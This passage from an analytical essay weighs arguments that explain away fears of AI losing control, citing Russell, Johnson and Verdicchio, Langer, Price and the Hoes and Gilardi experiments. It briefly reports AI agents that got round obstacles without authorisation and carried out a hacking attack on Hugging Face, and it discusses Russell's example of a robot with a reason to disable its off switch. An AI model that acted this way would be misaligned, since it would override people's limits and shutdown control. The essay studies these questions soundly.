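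This is a good reply to someone whose only evidence is that a chatbot sounded sinister. Vividness can also explain why some images of AI spread more than others. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's scenarios are easy to talk about, but that they aren't necessarily where the greatest risk lies.

Explaining where the fear comes from is a much weaker reply to Stuart Russell's argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. Anyone can check that argument without knowing what led Russell to believe it. Boudry makes the same point about the belief that there is no largest prime number. If you have the proof, it doesn't matter that you were drunk when you first believed it.

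But Russell's argument doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have such a goal or how well people could contain it, so experts have to use their judgement. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction, at 5%. No one can check that figure step by step, so the origins of such estimates matter much more than the origins of Russell's argument. If the researchers had all picked up the same mood from the same novels, their agreement would be very weak evidence.

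People need to rely on judgement somewhat less now than when Chiang wrote. The records of July 2026 show agents getting round obstacles in ways nobody had authorised, and that evidence doesn't depend on how readers feel about robots. The records don't show how likely a catastrophe is, so a critic can still ask why one expert puts the chance at 5% and another at 50%.

### The people behind the program

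In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio also diagnose the fear, but their case depends less on psychology than the others do. They blame three mistakes. People overlook the humans who build, run and maintain AI systems. The paper calls this "sociotechnical blindness", a term later used in an anxiety scale. People also confuse the autonomy of machines with human autonomy, and they imagine the end point of AI's development without considering the steps that would lead there.

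To explain why people are afraid, this account needs evidence about frightened people, but the paper offers only a few films and texts. The account also doesn't fit some of the best-known warnings. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research blamed an "out-of-control race" between AI labs, so the people who signed it had not overlooked the labs. Azaïs quotes the passage in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*.

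Whether these points are true of AI doesn't depend on who is afraid. Johnson and Verdicchio observe that a program does nothing by itself. A trading program needs computers, an exchange and people who want to make money, and trading bots could not keep a stock market going if there were no companies behind the shares. They are right, and this is a good objection to stories in which machines manage without people overnight. But people may be unable to get rid of a system even if it depends on them, just as a host may be unable to get rid of a tapeworm.

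Johnson and Verdicchio are partly right about autonomy. When non-experts hear that a machine is autonomous, they may imagine something with free will and interests of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio find the same confusion in Stephen Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into computers and robs banks to get better at chess. They object that somebody had to give the robot the means to do harm. But Omohundro's argument requires only a machine that reliably works towards winning, not one with human autonomy.

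The Hugging Face attack supports each side on one point. The agents behaved much as Omohundro predicted, but OpenAI had made the attack possible by testing the hacking skills of agents it had failed to isolate.

Johnson and Verdicchio also stress that people will have made decisions at every stage of AI's development. This is almost certainly true, but planners and house buyers also made all the decisions that shaped the car city, and none of them chose the result.

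The conclusion of *AI Anxiety* is milder than its opening suggests. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that switching it off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They think people should direct their anxiety at those who decide how to design AI and when it is ready for use. A regulator could follow this advice completely and still believe that AI may escape control. The paper is mostly about facts, so it avoids the genetic fallacy, but those facts don't contradict that belief.

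### Debunking confidence

If an irrational cause counts against the fear of losing control, it should also count against confidence in keeping it. The psychologist Ellen Langer described one possible cause of such confidence in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar, and some chose their ticket while others were assigned one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

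Langer thought that people become overconfident when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, for instance by involving choices or familiar material. AI developers make many choices about systems they know well, so they might feel in control whether or not they were, as the second step requires.

This argument also has gaps. In 2021 Joowon Klusowski and colleagues reported 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which choosing rarely led people to think they were more likely to win. Developers also have some influence over their systems, whereas people who buy lottery tickets can't influence the draw. To find out whether developers' confidence is an illusion, researchers could ask them to predict how often a safeguard will hold, let outsiders attack it, and compare the predictions with the results.

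Calm has other possible causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. Money can also be a cause. The venture capital firm a16z, which describes AI as possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created, invests in AI companies, so it would have a reason to write this even if AI were dangerous.

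Critics make the same accusation against people who give warnings. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial claiming that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. If firms can profit from both alarm and reassurance, we can't tell from the profit motive which is mistaken.

So both debunking arguments may succeed, leaving neither the worried nor the calm with much support from their feelings. Price argues that the burden of proof is still unequal, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

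His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster seals argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. The managers had an obvious motive for optimism, but the evidence that they were wrong came from the seals.

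Price suggests that the limit on risk for a danger to the whole species should be at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. To dismiss the AI worry, a critic would then have to show that the chance of disaster is extremely small. A debunking argument can't show this, because at most it returns an estimate to what it was before the experts spoke.

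Price's rule seems to let people block any project by inventing a large enough catastrophe. He replies that AI is different because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. But debunkers distrust those estimates, so his reply will persuade only people who already give the experts some credit.

The rule is more convincing as advice about precautions than as advice about what to believe. Hospitals test everyone with chest pain for a heart attack, even though most are not having one. Similarly, a person may be right to jump at a rustle in the leaves even without good reason to believe that an enemy is there.

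### Whether the fear draws attention from present harms

Many critics would say the fear does damage even if nobody can refute it. Azaïs, who follows Ellul, reads the tale of a machine takeover as a picture of how passive people already are toward technology. He thinks the tale discourages criticism that is more rational, including criticism of how AI reduces people to machines. The Nature editorial likewise compared warnings of catastrophe to a magician's sleight of hand.

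Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 3,000 from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms, such as bias or misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

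Participants then rated what AI can cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about threats to humanity changed the ratings for present harms, compared with no headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

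| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
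| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, most of these changes should be negative. Only the change in the impact rating in the second study is negative, and the larger third study did not replicate it. People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in the first and third studies. This gives the debunking argument a little support as applied to the general public, because the headlines made people slightly more worried and presumably would have done so whether or not they were true.

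In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a defender of the AI worry welcomed the finding but objected that Hoes had called the danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. He argued that if she was biased, it was against the worry. This is also an argument from origins, and a fair one, since people seldom invent results that help a view they mock.

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading, but the accusation is often about institutions. A member of parliament can remain as worried about biased software as before and still spend a committee's whole year on extinction. To test the accusation against institutions, researchers would have to follow hearings, budgets and news coverage over several years.

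Later work raises the opposite doubt, that warnings of extinction hold too little attention to distract people much from other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns built on these warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run or study such campaigns, which gives them useful experience but also a stake in the answer. They published in November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners a real event to cite.
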